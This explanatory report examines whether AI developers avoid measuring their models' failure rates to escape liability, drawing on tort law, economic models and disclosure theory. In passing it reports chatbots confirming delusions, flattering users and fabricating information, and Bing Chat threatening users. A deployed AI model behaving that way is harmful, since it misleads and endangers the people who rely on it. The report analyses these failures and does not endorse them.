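# Strategic ignorance by AI developers about their own models' failure rates

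## What it means for a developer not to know its failure rate

An AI model's failure rate is the share of uses, or of test cases, in which the model does some specified harmful or wrong thing. A low rate can still mean many failures. A chatbot that fails in one of every 1,000 conversations will fail a million times in a billion conversations. Large developers operate at that scale. In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that its models had reached more than one billion active users, according to CTV News, so one conversation per user would add up to more than a billion.

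If a model fails in one of every 1,000 conversations, a user who starts 1,000 in a year will meet one failure on average, and may well mistake it for a good answer. No single user can see the pattern, but the developer can estimate the rate by counting failures in a sample of all users' conversations. If it never does, the rate may stay unknown to everyone. Strategic ignorance means choosing not to obtain available information because having it would bring blame, cost or an obligation to act. The questions for this report are whether AI developers have reason to avoid learning their own models' failure rates, and whether they do avoid it.

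*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured a rate close to the one in the example. It studied 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper. One model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest for their potential to leave the user with false beliefs. The potential was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. The paper calculates that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations a day. These conversations could distort someone's beliefs, but the transcripts often don't show whether they did. Waiting for complaints would not have revealed the problem, because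 users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than the average conversation.

### Failures, tests and rates

Hallucination, the best-known failure, is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a court case that never happened. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Manipulation is influence on a person's beliefs or choices that works by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead defines manipulation as influence that works without the person's full awareness or understanding. A test based on one definition will count cases that the other excludes.

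Developers look for such failures with evaluations. An evaluation is a planned test that yields a score or rate for some model behaviour. Typically the developer writes a set of prompts, collects the model's answers, and has people or another model grade them. It then reports some of the results in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe test results and safeguards. (Google and some others call theirs a model card.)

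A measured failure rate depends on what the testers count as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures as the failure rate times the number of queries, and computes the rate under three definitions. The researchers collected 9,000 answers from each model to the same 90 prompts. Their strict definition covers only harmful answers, the medium one adds answers that did not refuse the request, and the broad one also adds gibberish. The same set of answers therefore yields three failure rates, each with its own forecast of how many incidents to expect after release.

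The average also depends on whose conversations go into it. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. A developer that knows only its overall rate knows little about the people most at risk.

Small tests can miss rare failures altogether. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and the test cases are independent, the chance that an evaluation of 500 prompts finds no failures is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. With 3,000 prompts, the developer has a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To have roughly a two-in-three chance of estimating the rate to within about 10%, it would need to see around 100 failures, which takes some 100,000 cases. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds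 to thousands of queries, compared with the billions that deployed models process every day. So a developer can run an honest test, find nothing, and release a model that goes on to fail a million times. After release, the developer has enough cases to measure the rate, provided that somebody examines the conversations.

### Four reasons for a missing number

When a system card has no figure for, say, how often the model makes a suicidal user worse, a reader cannot tell why. There are four possible reasons, and people often confuse them.

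The harm may not yet be measurable. To find out whether months of conversation deepened a user's delusions, a developer would have to know how that person would have fared without the chatbot, which cannot be learned from transcripts alone. Bengio and colleagues write that, for most risks, systematic data on how common and severe the harms are remains limited.

A developer may also have the conversations and a workable way of grading them, but not have measured how often the harm occurs. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that this is a wrong in itself, based on the duties that trustees and professional advisers owe to people who depend on their judgment. A user who reads one exchange at a time has little chance of noticing a drift over months, while the developer can see it in aggregate data. Lange therefore holds that a developer that could detect such a pattern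 and does not is in breach of its duty, whether or not it could have prevented the harm. This is a moral argument, and courts don't have to accept it. Lange also concedes that a developer would have to watch its users more closely to know more about them.

A third possibility is that the developer measured its failure rate but did not publish it. This is non-disclosure rather than ignorance, because someone inside the company knows the number. Mandatory disclosure, a legal duty to publish or report what one already knows, would make the number available. But it would not require a company that had never measured its failure rate to do so, and might give it another reason not to. Only mandatory measurement, a legal duty to run specified tests or monitoring, would require that company to measure.

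Finally, the developer may have measured the failure rate and shipped the model anyway. This is sometimes the worst case, but developers routinely release models that they know will hallucinate at some rate. Whether that is acceptable depends on how high the rate is, how bad the failures are, what a fix would have required and what the developer told its users. A company can also publish an uncomfortable figure and keep the product running, as OpenAI did with its estimates of how many users show signs of crisis.

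A developer's ignorance of its model's failure rate is strategic only if the developer could measure the rate but hasn't, because it wants to avoid the consequences of knowing. If a team never thought of the test, or ran out of time to do it before launch, its ignorance isn't strategic.

The hardest distinction to enforce is between harms that nobody can measure and harms that nobody has measured, because the developer usually decides which is which. Lange proposes that a developer that calls monitoring infeasible should submit the claim to independent reviewers, who would see its monitoring systems and cost models and could publish their findings. Ignorance can also be partial. A developer might test single exchanges thoroughly but not long conversations, or one team might know a failure rate that the executives who approve the release have deliberately not asked for.

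### Rational and strategic ignorance

Most of what a company does not know is not worth finding out. Trimmer and colleagues, in a chapter of the collection *Deliberate Ignorance*, write that if information is very expensive, a choice not to acquire it "would come as no surprise". They reserve the term deliberate ignorance for information that the agent could have had at little or no cost.

Standard economics has trouble explaining why anyone would refuse inexpensive information. In the textbook model, free information cannot leave a lone decision maker worse off on average, because they can ignore anything useless. But it can when other people react to what the decision maker knows. If a plaintiff, a regulator or a journalist can later establish that a company had a figure in its files, then having the figure exposes the company to harm beyond the cost of the test.

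Let *V* be what the developer expects to gain by acting on the test result, *C* the cost of the test, and *K* the loss it expects from having known the result. A developer that faced no blame would run the test whenever *V* is greater than *C*. Rational ignorance is the case where *V* is less than *C*, so the test is not worth running even for a developer with nothing to fear from the result. Strategic ignorance is the case where *V* is greater than *C* but less than *C* + *K*, so the developer skips a test it would have run if it did not fear the result.

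Suppose, for example, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a defect that will cost the developer $5 million in lost customers unless it is fixed, and that the developer could fix it for $1 million if it knew. Testing is then worth 10% of the $4 million saving, or $400,000. The test costs $200,000, so a developer with no fear of blame runs it. Now suppose that a written record of the defect would add $3 million to what the developer pays users whom the model has already harmed. This makes *K*, the expected added liability, $300,000. Testing now has a total expected cost of $500,000, which exceeds the $400,000 gain, so the developer is better off not testing. If the test itself cost $600,000, the developer would skip it regardless of *K*.

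*V* counts only the developer's own gains, so ignorance that is rational for a company can still be bad for its users, who bear losses that the company doesn't. *K* can be negative if a record of careful testing helps the developer win lawsuits or reassure regulators. The prospect of blame then gives the developer a reason to measure more than it otherwise would.

### How the law treats what a company knew

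Much of *K* comes from the law, and three kinds of liability treat knowledge differently.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The test is what a careful company would have done and found out, so a developer can be liable for a danger it should have noticed but didn't. Lawyers call this constructive knowledge.

Under strict liability, a company is liable for harm whether or not it took care. The developer's knowledge does not determine whether it must compensate the victim, though evidence that it knew may lead a jury to award more.

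Other claims require knowledge or something close to it. Courts award punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, mainly against defendants who acted maliciously or consciously disregarded a serious risk. Fraud generally requires a false statement that the speaker knew was false or made recklessly. In the United States, public figures who sue for defamation must prove much the same, as would a politician whom a chatbot falsely accused of a crime. A developer that has not measured its failure rate looks safest against these claims, but under the doctrine of willful blindness, courts can treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it.

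### Three views

People disagree about whether developers benefit from not knowing their models' failure rates. Some think they do, because a known rate gives plaintiffs evidence and creates pressure for expensive fixes. Others think developers gain by measuring, because they need the rate to improve the product, win over customers and prove in court that they took care. A third group attributes the gaps in measurement to difficulty and haste, because the harms are hard to define, the tests are immature, and companies release models faster than anyone can study them.

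The first two views differ mostly on *K*, including whether it is a cost at all. In the view that difficulty and haste are the cause, the main factor is *C*, which includes the cost of delaying a launch. More than one view could be right about the same company. A developer might gain by measuring hallucination, which business customers care about, but lose by measuring how its chatbot affects people in crisis.

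The disagreement depends on several questions of fact. One is whether people actually turn down easily obtained information to escape blame, or whether the arithmetic only implies that they should. Another is whether ignorance protects a company in court, since *K* shrinks if judges and juries punish a failure to look as severely as they punish knowledge. A third is what firms do once they suspect bad news, and the history of companies in other industries that researched the harm done by their own products bears on this.

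The location of the gaps in AI developers' records matters more than their number because it can help show what caused them. Gaps caused by fear of blame should cluster around harms that are easy to measure but risky to know about, while those caused by difficulty should cluster where measurement is hard, whatever the legal risk. The cause also affects whether a legal duty to measure would help. Such a duty would compel developers that would rather not look, but where the obstacle is difficulty, it would require tests that nobody yet knows how to build.

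## The view that developers gain by not measuring

Some legal scholars think the threat of lawsuits gives AI developers a reason not to study their models' failures. The fullest version of this view is in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation by Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. He argued in the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, was the best way to regulate AI. Most of the 2026 article defends negligence against rival liability rules, but it concludes that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

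The argument starts with ordinary manufacturers of dangerous products, which, Ramakrishnan writes, "often have perverse incentives to refrain from testing those products". A company that finds evidence of danger may also have reason not to weigh it carefully, disclose it or investigate further. Much of this incentive comes from the market, because news of a risk damages a company's reputation and invites scrutiny. Lawsuits add to it. A company can cite its testing in court as evidence of diligence, but the test records also create "attack surface for plaintiffs' attorneys". They may help to prove that the product can cause the injury, and they show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages.

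Lawyers who litigate over toxic chemicals have known for decades that companies can gain by not testing their products. Ramakrishnan gives two reasons to expect the problem to be worse in AI. First, US agencies can set safety standards, demand data or order recalls for cars, chemicals and consumer goods, which gives the makers a reason to test that AI developers mostly lack. Second, the expertise is inside the AI firms, so if a developer does not investigate its model, few outsiders have the staff, computing power and access to do so. Several employees of METR, a leading independent tester of AI models, used to work at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Ramakrishnan suspects that many such experts still hold shares in their former employers. Independent testers also depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access to the models, so they have reason not to upset them.

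Some of the most serious risks, such as AI systems evading human control or helping someone make a biological weapon, are still poorly understood. Governments may need better information about these risks more than anything else, so a legal system that discourages companies from producing it does more damage in AI than in a mature industry.

Ramakrishnan doesn't think AI companies act purely out of self-interest, but considers it unwise to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers. This argument is about incentives, so it cannot establish that any developer has skipped a test. Some of the article's own evidence suggests that developers can gain by testing. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a lawsuit over a model's dangerous behaviour by saying nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions.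 In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a 2025 suit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing". OpenAI evidently saw those results as a defence. But a company can only cite tests it ran, and it will prefer to cite those that went well, so the filings are weak evidence about tests developers chose not to run.

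### Why strict liability would not solve it

If knowledge is a problem because it proves fault, one remedy would be strict liability, which makes fault irrelevant. Ramakrishnan thinks this would help in one respect and do harm in another.

Strict liability would give companies less reason to avoid testing. A plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness, and a test report that the company ignored is good evidence of it. Under strict liability, the plaintiff no longer needs the report for that purpose. The company would still have some reason to fear the report, because proof that it knew can raise awards for pain and suffering and lead to punitive damages. Legislatures could abolish both kinds of damages, but Ramakrishnan thinks that would sacrifice too much, because compensation alone is often too small to make companies careful.

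Under both negligence and strict liability, a victim must prove that the product caused the injury. There is little else to prove under strict liability, so evidence that the product can cause harm hurts the company more. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that must choose between keeping a model on its own servers, where it can log what people do with it, and publishing the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a copy. Publishing the weights makes misuse more likely, but it also makes it harder for the victims of a cyberattack to show which model the attacker used. The need to prove causation therefore gives the developer a reason to make the riskier choice under both rules. Only negligence also gives it a reason to keep the model and the logs, because a court may decide that publishing the weights was itself careless.

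Ramakrishnan concludes that no choice of liability rule can fix the problem. Legislatures could add penalties for failing to investigate, but the law would ultimately have to require developers to investigate their models' risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

### Liability that depends on what the company knew

Three years earlier, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley had noticed a similar incentive in the law on harmful speech. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), they wrote that developers might try to escape claims that require recklessness or worse "by not inquiring into what their model says or why".

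Suppose a chatbot keeps telling users, falsely, that a certain politician took bribes. Henderson and colleagues think a company may be liable if it knows its model regularly makes this particular statement and does nothing. Knowing only that chatbots make things up is probably not enough to make it liable. A developer is therefore fairly safe with that general knowledge, but a test that identifies specific falsehoods about specific people could increase its legal risk. Fixing the problem can also increase that risk, because retraining a model to stop making a certain kind of statement is evidence that the company knew the model could make it.

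Henderson and colleagues saw the same pattern in Section 230, a 1996 US law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, and wrote that companies that "put their head in the sand may be immune". It was unclear in 2023 whether the law covered chatbots. If it did, a developer might keep its immunity when its system merely quoted horrific material from the web, but lose it if it had trained the system to write something safer.

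The article also describes an incentive against ignorance, since efforts to correct a model count as reasonable care in a negligence case. Courts could also weaken the reward for ignorance by applying willful blindness more widely, or by deciding that general knowledge is enough, but in 2023 it was unclear whether they would. For defamation by AI, the article proposes judging a company by whether it used standard practices for reducing false statements, rather than by what it knew.

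Even negligence law may reward ignorance if courts assume that a careful company would have found out little. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* starts from the rule that people are responsible only for harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. This rule works well enough between humans, who can usually guess what other humans will do, but AI systems fail in ways that people don't guess. One image classifier seemed very good at recognising wolves until researchers discovered that it was recognising the snow behind them. Nobody would foresee such an error without tests, so whether a harm is foreseeable depends on whether the developer has looked for it. Rane writes that the companies best placed to look "are the ones currently least incentivized to do so".

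Rane would reverse the burden of proof. Courts would presume that an AI system behaves unpredictably and should not make decisions that could seriously harm people. A developer could rebut this presumption by publishing detailed tests of the system's behaviour, having independent parties test it on a representative range of real uses, and letting them verify the data. A developer that had not tested its system would have no evidence to rebut the presumption.

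The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini publish system cards, so Rane is wrong to write that they do not publish any tests of how their models could go wrong. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues quoted OpenAI's card for GPT-4, which listed dangerous requests that early versions of the model had answered. The incentive Rane describes has not stopped developers from testing altogether, and at most it could explain why particular tests are missing.

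A shortage of evidence can also protect a company from regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that politicians often ask for proof of harm before they act, and that developers hold much of it. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Under such a standard, lawmakers have less reason to address harms that developers don't measure, or measure and keep to themselves.

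The main example Casper and colleagues give is a case of silence rather than ignorance. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an AI assistant for browsing the web, and users found that it sometimes turned hostile and threatened them. Microsoft patched the product but never published a report on the decisions that had led to this behaviour. Casper and colleagues attribute the lack of a report to public relations. Microsoft may have learned exactly what went wrong, and if so, a duty to disclose would have been enough to make that public.

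### A worked example

A simple model shows when a developer gains by not testing. Before launch, the developer can pay *T* for a test that reveals for certain whether its AI has a serious flaw. The chance that the flaw exists is *q*. If the test finds it, the developer can fix it at a cost of *F*, or it can ship anyway and pay *K*, the liability of a company that knew. It will do whichever is cheaper. If it skips the test it will ship, and if the flaw exists it will pay *U*, the liability of a company that did not know. (*K* is now the whole bill for a company that knew. In the previous section it was only the extra loss from knowing.)

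The expected costs are:

- with the test: *T* + *q* × (the smaller of *F* and *K*)
- without the test: *q* × *U*

The developer tests only if *U* is greater than the smaller of *F* and *K*, plus *T*/*q*.

Suppose the test costs $1 million, the chance of a flaw is 30%, a fix costs $40 million, and the liability is $100 million for a company that knew about the flaw and $20 million for one that didn't. With the test, the developer expects to pay 1 + 0.3 × 40, or $13 million. Without it, the developer expects to pay 0.3 × 20, or $6 million, so it does not test. If the flaw would do $80 million of harm, society expects to lose $24 million without the test and $13 million with it. By staying ignorant, the developer saves $7 million and leaves society $11 million worse off. It would run the test only if the liability for a company that didn't know were above about $43.3 million.

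The table changes one or two of these numbers at a time.

| Change (in $ million) | Expected cost with test | Expected cost without test | Does the developer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 6 | No |
| The test is free (*T* = 0) | 12 | 6 | No |
| Much harsher liability for knowing (*K* = 500) | 13 | 6 | No |
| Knowing adds nothing to liability (*K* = 20) | 7 | 6 | No |
| More liability for not knowing (*U* = 50) | 13 | 15 | Yes |
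| The developer always pays for the full harm (*K* = *U* = 80) | 13 | 24 | Yes |

The developer would refuse even a free test. It would pay up to $6 million not to learn the result, because after a bad result it would have to spend $40 million on a fix to avoid $100 million in liability.

The main obstacle to testing is that *U* is lower than the cost of a fix, not that liability for knowing is heavy. In the table, even when *K* falls to $20 million, the developer doesn't pay for the test, because it would ship the model whatever the result. A high *K* gives the developer a reason to refuse even free information, but it also makes a developer that does find a flaw fix it. If legislators cut *K* to encourage testing, the developer would no longer mind knowing about the flaw, but it would still ship the model without fixing it.

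A developer that finds a flaw before launch can escape liability by fixing it. After launch, a fix no longer removes all liability, because some users have already been harmed. Suppose that *U*, the liability for harm still to come, is $60 million. Before launch, the developer would test, since $13 million is less than $18 million. Now suppose that after launch, a record of the flaw would add $20 million to what the developer owes for past injuries. Testing would then cost 1 + 0.3 × (40 + 20), or $19 million, against $18 million for not testing, so the developer would stop testing. If developers do behave this way, their monitoring of real conversations should have larger gaps than their tests before release.

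The result then depends on how far *U* falls short of the harm. It can fall short because victims never learn that a model injured them or cannot prove it. Ramakrishnan discusses a problem, raised by another law professor, Gabriel Weil, that would make *U* smaller still. A plaintiff who proves that a developer should have tested more must also prove that more testing would have prevented the injury, which is hard to do with a system that nobody fully understands. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the standard of proof when it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. Bankruptcy also limits *U*, because a developer cannot pay out more than it has.

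Sometimes *U* is zero. Rane imagines a hiring tool that has learned to reject student athletes, or everyone from a certain postal district. US law does not protect these groups, so rejected applicants have no grounds to sue and the developer has no legal reason to check.

### How this compares with other formal models

The standard economic analysis is more optimistic about strict liability than Ramakrishnan is. Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, showed that strict liability leads companies to gather the amount of information that is best for society. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, summarise and extend this result. The last row of the table illustrates why the result holds. When the developer pays for all the harm whether or not it knew, *K* and *U* both equal the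 harm, and the developer's costs are the same as society's.

Shavell found that the outcome under negligence depends on how courts treat a failure to test. *U* can be as high as the full harm if they treat it as careless in itself, but may be close to zero if they look only at what the developer did about the dangers it knew of. In a companion paper, Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can lead companies to learn too much. A company that learns exactly what care the law demands can provide it and then pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so the information is worth more to the company than to society.

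The disagreement with Ramakrishnan is about what courts can observe. Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume that courts work perfectly and that the size of the damage reveals afterwards whether the activity was dangerous. These assumptions suit a factory explosion, but they poorly describe psychological harm to a chatbot's user, because it may take the developer's own data to establish that the chatbot played any part. In such cases *U* is lower than *K* even under strict liability.

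Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when companies can insure against liability, even free information can make them worse off, under strict liability as well as under negligence. A company that does not know how dangerous its product is can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk. If it finds out before buying, its premium will rise or fall depending on what it learns, and a risk-averse company may prefer not to take that gamble. This may matter less for AI than for other products, because major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI from their corporate liability policies.

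*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models an AI developer that can release its system to everyone or try it on a limited group first. Nobody punishes the developer for knowing about a flaw, but it still makes the wrong choices for society about testing and release, because it does not bear all of the harm and is more optimistic than everyone else. In the worked example, suppose the developer must pay for the full $80 million of harm but believes the chance of a flaw is 2% rather than 30%. It expects to pay $1.8 million if it tests and $1.6 million if it doesn't, so it does not test. Making the developer pay for harm is therefore not enough when it sincerely believes harm is very unlikely. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should decide which systems need a limited trial, then use the results to decide on full release.

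They also report that people used to think it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, which Guerreiro and colleagues regard as a trial of this kind. This is a counterexample to the idea that developers always prefer not to know. But the case concerns hacking, where a worrying result also shows that the product is powerful, while a finding that a chatbot makes suicidal users worse has no such benefit to the developer.

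De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, who relies on an AI system and may or may not check its answers. If the professional is liable for mistakes, they have the right incentive to check, but the developer has no reason to spend money on accuracy. If the developer is liable, it tends to have a reason to invest in accuracy, but the professional tends to have too little reason to check. In the model, making the professional liable is the better rule only when human checking is essential. The developer in the model decides how much to invest in accuracy but not whether to find out its failure rate, so the model bears on ignorance only indirectly. But where customers are liable, *U* and *K* are both near zero for the developer, and it has no legal reason to measure or fix hallucination.

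Developers can also take on liability by choice. Microsoft promised in 2023 to protect paying customers if copyright holders sued them over the output of its AI software. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can win customers and commit the company to investing more in avoiding the problem.

### What the worked example leaves out

The example includes only the costs of the test, the fix and the liability, and some of what it omits would make ignorance more expensive. If the company forbids testing, staff who want to know how their product affects people may test it anyway or leave. Outsiders can also test a model that is on sale, so a developer that chooses not to test cannot be sure that nobody else will.

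Evidence may also come out in ways the company does not control. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention. According to Rane, Tesla also long maintained that it did not have the data that would show the cause of the crash, until a forensic expert hired by the plaintiffs recovered it. A leaked email in which an engineer worries about a flaw could have a similar effect. The developer would then face something closer to *K* than to *U*, without having had the chance to fix the problem.

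The risk of leaks can also be a reason not to test, since a developer has less to fear from results it expects to stay secret. Reputation can likewise be a reason to test or not to test, because both bad results and the discovery that a company never checked can cause a scandal.

The largest omission is probably lost sales. If the flaw would also drive customers away, the developer has a commercial reason to find it. With the original numbers, it would run the test if the flaw could cost it more than about $23.3 million in lost business.

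## The view that developers gain by measuring

Some people argue that developers gain by measuring their models' failure rates. Customers want a model that works, so a developer that knows its failure rate and lowers it should win business from one that doesn't. Proponents also argue that test records protect a developer in court, and that if a developer publishes nothing, buyers will suspect that its failure rate is high.

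### Reliability as part of the product

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune in 2023 that many of the company's early customers were businesses that cared a lot about the model not making facts up. CIO Dive reported that Amodei told an Amazon conference in Washington that Anthropic focused heavily on safety and reducing hallucinations, and that this didn't conflict with having the best model.

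Daniela Amodei, the company's president, goes further in *Anthropic’s Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*. She says no customer asks for a less safe product, and compares Anthropic's reports on its models' weaknesses to a carmaker's crash-test studies. A video of a dummy flying through a windscreen may shock people, but it can sell the car if the carmaker has since made it safer. Both Amodeis sell a product with a reputation for safety, so their statements are weak evidence of what customers want, but better evidence that at least one large developer expects to profit from measuring.

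Business customers can also run their own tests. A bank that wants a chatbot to answer questions about mortgages can give several models 300 old customer questions and count the mistakes. A model that fails 2% of the time would make about 6 mistakes, and one that fails 10% of the time would make about 30. A developer that had never measured its model's failure rate might learn that it was too high only after losing the contract. But if a model did something dangerous in only one of every 1,300 conversations, the bank would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing it. Customers' tests therefore put pressure on developers to reduce common errors but very little to reduce rare ones.

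A developer also needs to know the rate to lower it. Engineers who retrain a model to hallucinate less have to compare the new version with the old one, and detecting a small improvement takes a large test. They need about 5,300 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4% to 3% at the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company that competes on accuracy has to count errors all the time, whether or not any customer asks for the figure.

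### Test records as proof of care

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to lawsuits. They point out that US courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, which can require more than common practice. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, though most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, a court could fault a developer for skipping an inexpensive evaluation that none of its competitors ran.

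Voluntary standards can also help a court decide what is reasonable. The risk management framework for AI from NIST, the US standards agency, suggests that developers plan how to halt a system whose risks are unacceptable. Kierans and colleagues think that if a company publicly acknowledges catastrophic risks and promises to follow such standards but doesn't, it will struggle to explain why in court.

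Kierans and colleagues take their evidence that records reduce liability from other industries. Decker and Rauhut interviewed judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear power and found that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues contrast this with Japan before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where other researchers found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge about nuclear safety.

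Nuclear power and aviation are only loosely comparable to AI. US law caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, and aviation authorities require detailed records of safety-critical software, so companies in these industries have much less choice about what to document. Kierans and colleagues also want lawmakers to cap the liability of AI developers that pass a safety certification. Developers would hardly need this reward if good records already gave them enough protection.

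Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits discourage testing, but also says negligence law can encourage it. A company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing and safeguards may save the company from bankruptcy after a disaster, because a court may find that it took reasonable care. The lawyer cannot make this argument under strict liability, and Ramakrishnan expects that executives and programmers who worry less about legal risk would then make more of the decisions.

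Suppose a developer worth $5 billion faces a 1% chance of a disaster that would bankrupt it, and a testing programme would reduce this to 0.8%. Under strict liability, the programme saves the developer an expected $10 million. Under negligence, suppose the developer would certainly lose in court without the programme but have a 50% chance of winning with it. The programme then reduces its expected loss from $50 million to $20 million, a saving of $30 million.

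Test records are a poor defence if they show that the developer found a flaw and shipped the model anyway. Developers therefore have the strongest legal reason to test when they expect good results or inexpensive fixes.

### Why buyers might treat silence as bad news

Economists have a further argument, known as unraveling, for why companies disclose even unflattering facts about their products. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller can withhold the number but cannot lie about it, and buyers know the seller has counted. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers can conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they can conclude the box is empty. This holds even for a monopolist,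 which has no competitor to expose it.

With several developers, the argument works step by step. Suppose five developers have hallucination rates of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%. Each knows its own rate and can prove it for free. Buyers know the five rates but not which developer has which. They will pay $100 for a model that never hallucinates, and $5 less for each percentage point of hallucination they expect.

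| Rates of the developers still silent | Average rate | Price if silent | Price if the best of them publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 6% | $70 | $90 |
| 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% | 7% | $65 | $80 |
| 6%, 8%, 10% | 8% | $60 | $70 |
| 8%, 10% | 9% | $55 | $60 |
| 10% | 10% | $50 | $50 |

When none of the five developers has published its failure rate, the best one can raise its price from $70 to $90 by publishing. Once it does, buyers expect less of the other four, so the next best gains by publishing too. This repeats until only the worst developer has nothing to gain, and buyers can work out its rate from the fact that it hasn't published.

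This can happen only if disclosure is inexpensive and buyers can check it. Hallucination rates are hard to check because they depend on how the developer ran the test. Buyers also have limited time. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) shows that if buyers can take in only a few facts, the seller will report the most favourable ones, and sensible buyers will assume that the rest are no better than the worst of those. A developer that had run fifty tests might publish the ten with the best results.

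Grossman suggests that a warranty can signal quality to buyers who can't check it directly. Few people can judge how well a factory built a car, but anyone can see when it breaks down, so a good manufacturer can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers will be suspicious of one that won't. An AI developer that guaranteed its model's answers would need to know the failure rate to set a price. But Grossman assumes that breakdowns depend only on the product's quality, while the damage from an AI model's errors also depends on what customers use it for and whether they check its answers.

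### Hiding among the untested

For unraveling to occur, buyers must also know that the seller has the information. Milgrom notes that the proof in effect lets buyers verify a statement like "I have reported everything I know." When a developer publishes no figure for some failure, buyers usually can't tell whether it has a bad figure or none at all. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that unraveling breaks down when buyers are unsure what the seller knows. Grubb (2011) writes in *Developing a Reputation for Reticence* that a seller can then conceal some bad news by passing as uninformed, and that how well this works depends on how likely buyers think it is that the seller has something to disclose.

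Suppose there are now ten developers, two at each of the five rates, and one of each pair has run the test. The tested developers with rates of 2%, 4% and 6% publish their results. Those with rates of 8% and 10% keep quiet, as do the five that never tested. These seven average a rate of about 6.9%, so buyers pay each of them about $65.70. The tested developer with a 10% rate gets about $15.70 more than it would if buyers knew its rate.

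Non-disclosure still leaves a developer with a reason to test, because it can publish a good result and hide a bad one. A developer that doesn't know its model's failure rate can expect an average price of about $74.30 if it tests and $65.70 if it doesn't, so it would pay up to $8.60 per sale to find out.

Strategic ignorance can be profitable when knowing about a bad result increases a developer's liability. Suppose a measured failure rate of 8% or 10% would add $30 per sale to the developer's expected liability, whether or not it published the result. There is a 40% chance of such a result, so testing adds an expected $12 per sale in liability, more than the $8.60 it gains. The developer is better off not testing, even if the test is free.

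The gain also depends on what other developers do. If all the others test, buyers will assume that a silent developer is hiding a rate of 10%, and pay it only $50. Testing then raises its expected price by $20, which is more than the $12 of liability. If none of the others test, buyers have no reason to think worse of a silent developer, and testing gains it only $6, which is less than the liability. The same companies under the same law could therefore all test or all refuse to, depending on what buyers expect.

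Buyers know that hallucination tests exist, so they have some reason to distrust a developer that publishes no results. They have much less reason to distrust a developer that has no figure for how often months of conversation deepen a user's delusions, because perhaps nobody can measure this.

### Are buyers sceptical enough?

Unraveling also requires buyers to assume the worst when a seller says nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act on the disclosure or the silence. The researchers also asked the players what they believed about each other.

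Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they thought receivers would react, and on average they judged this correctly. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough of senders who disclosed nothing.

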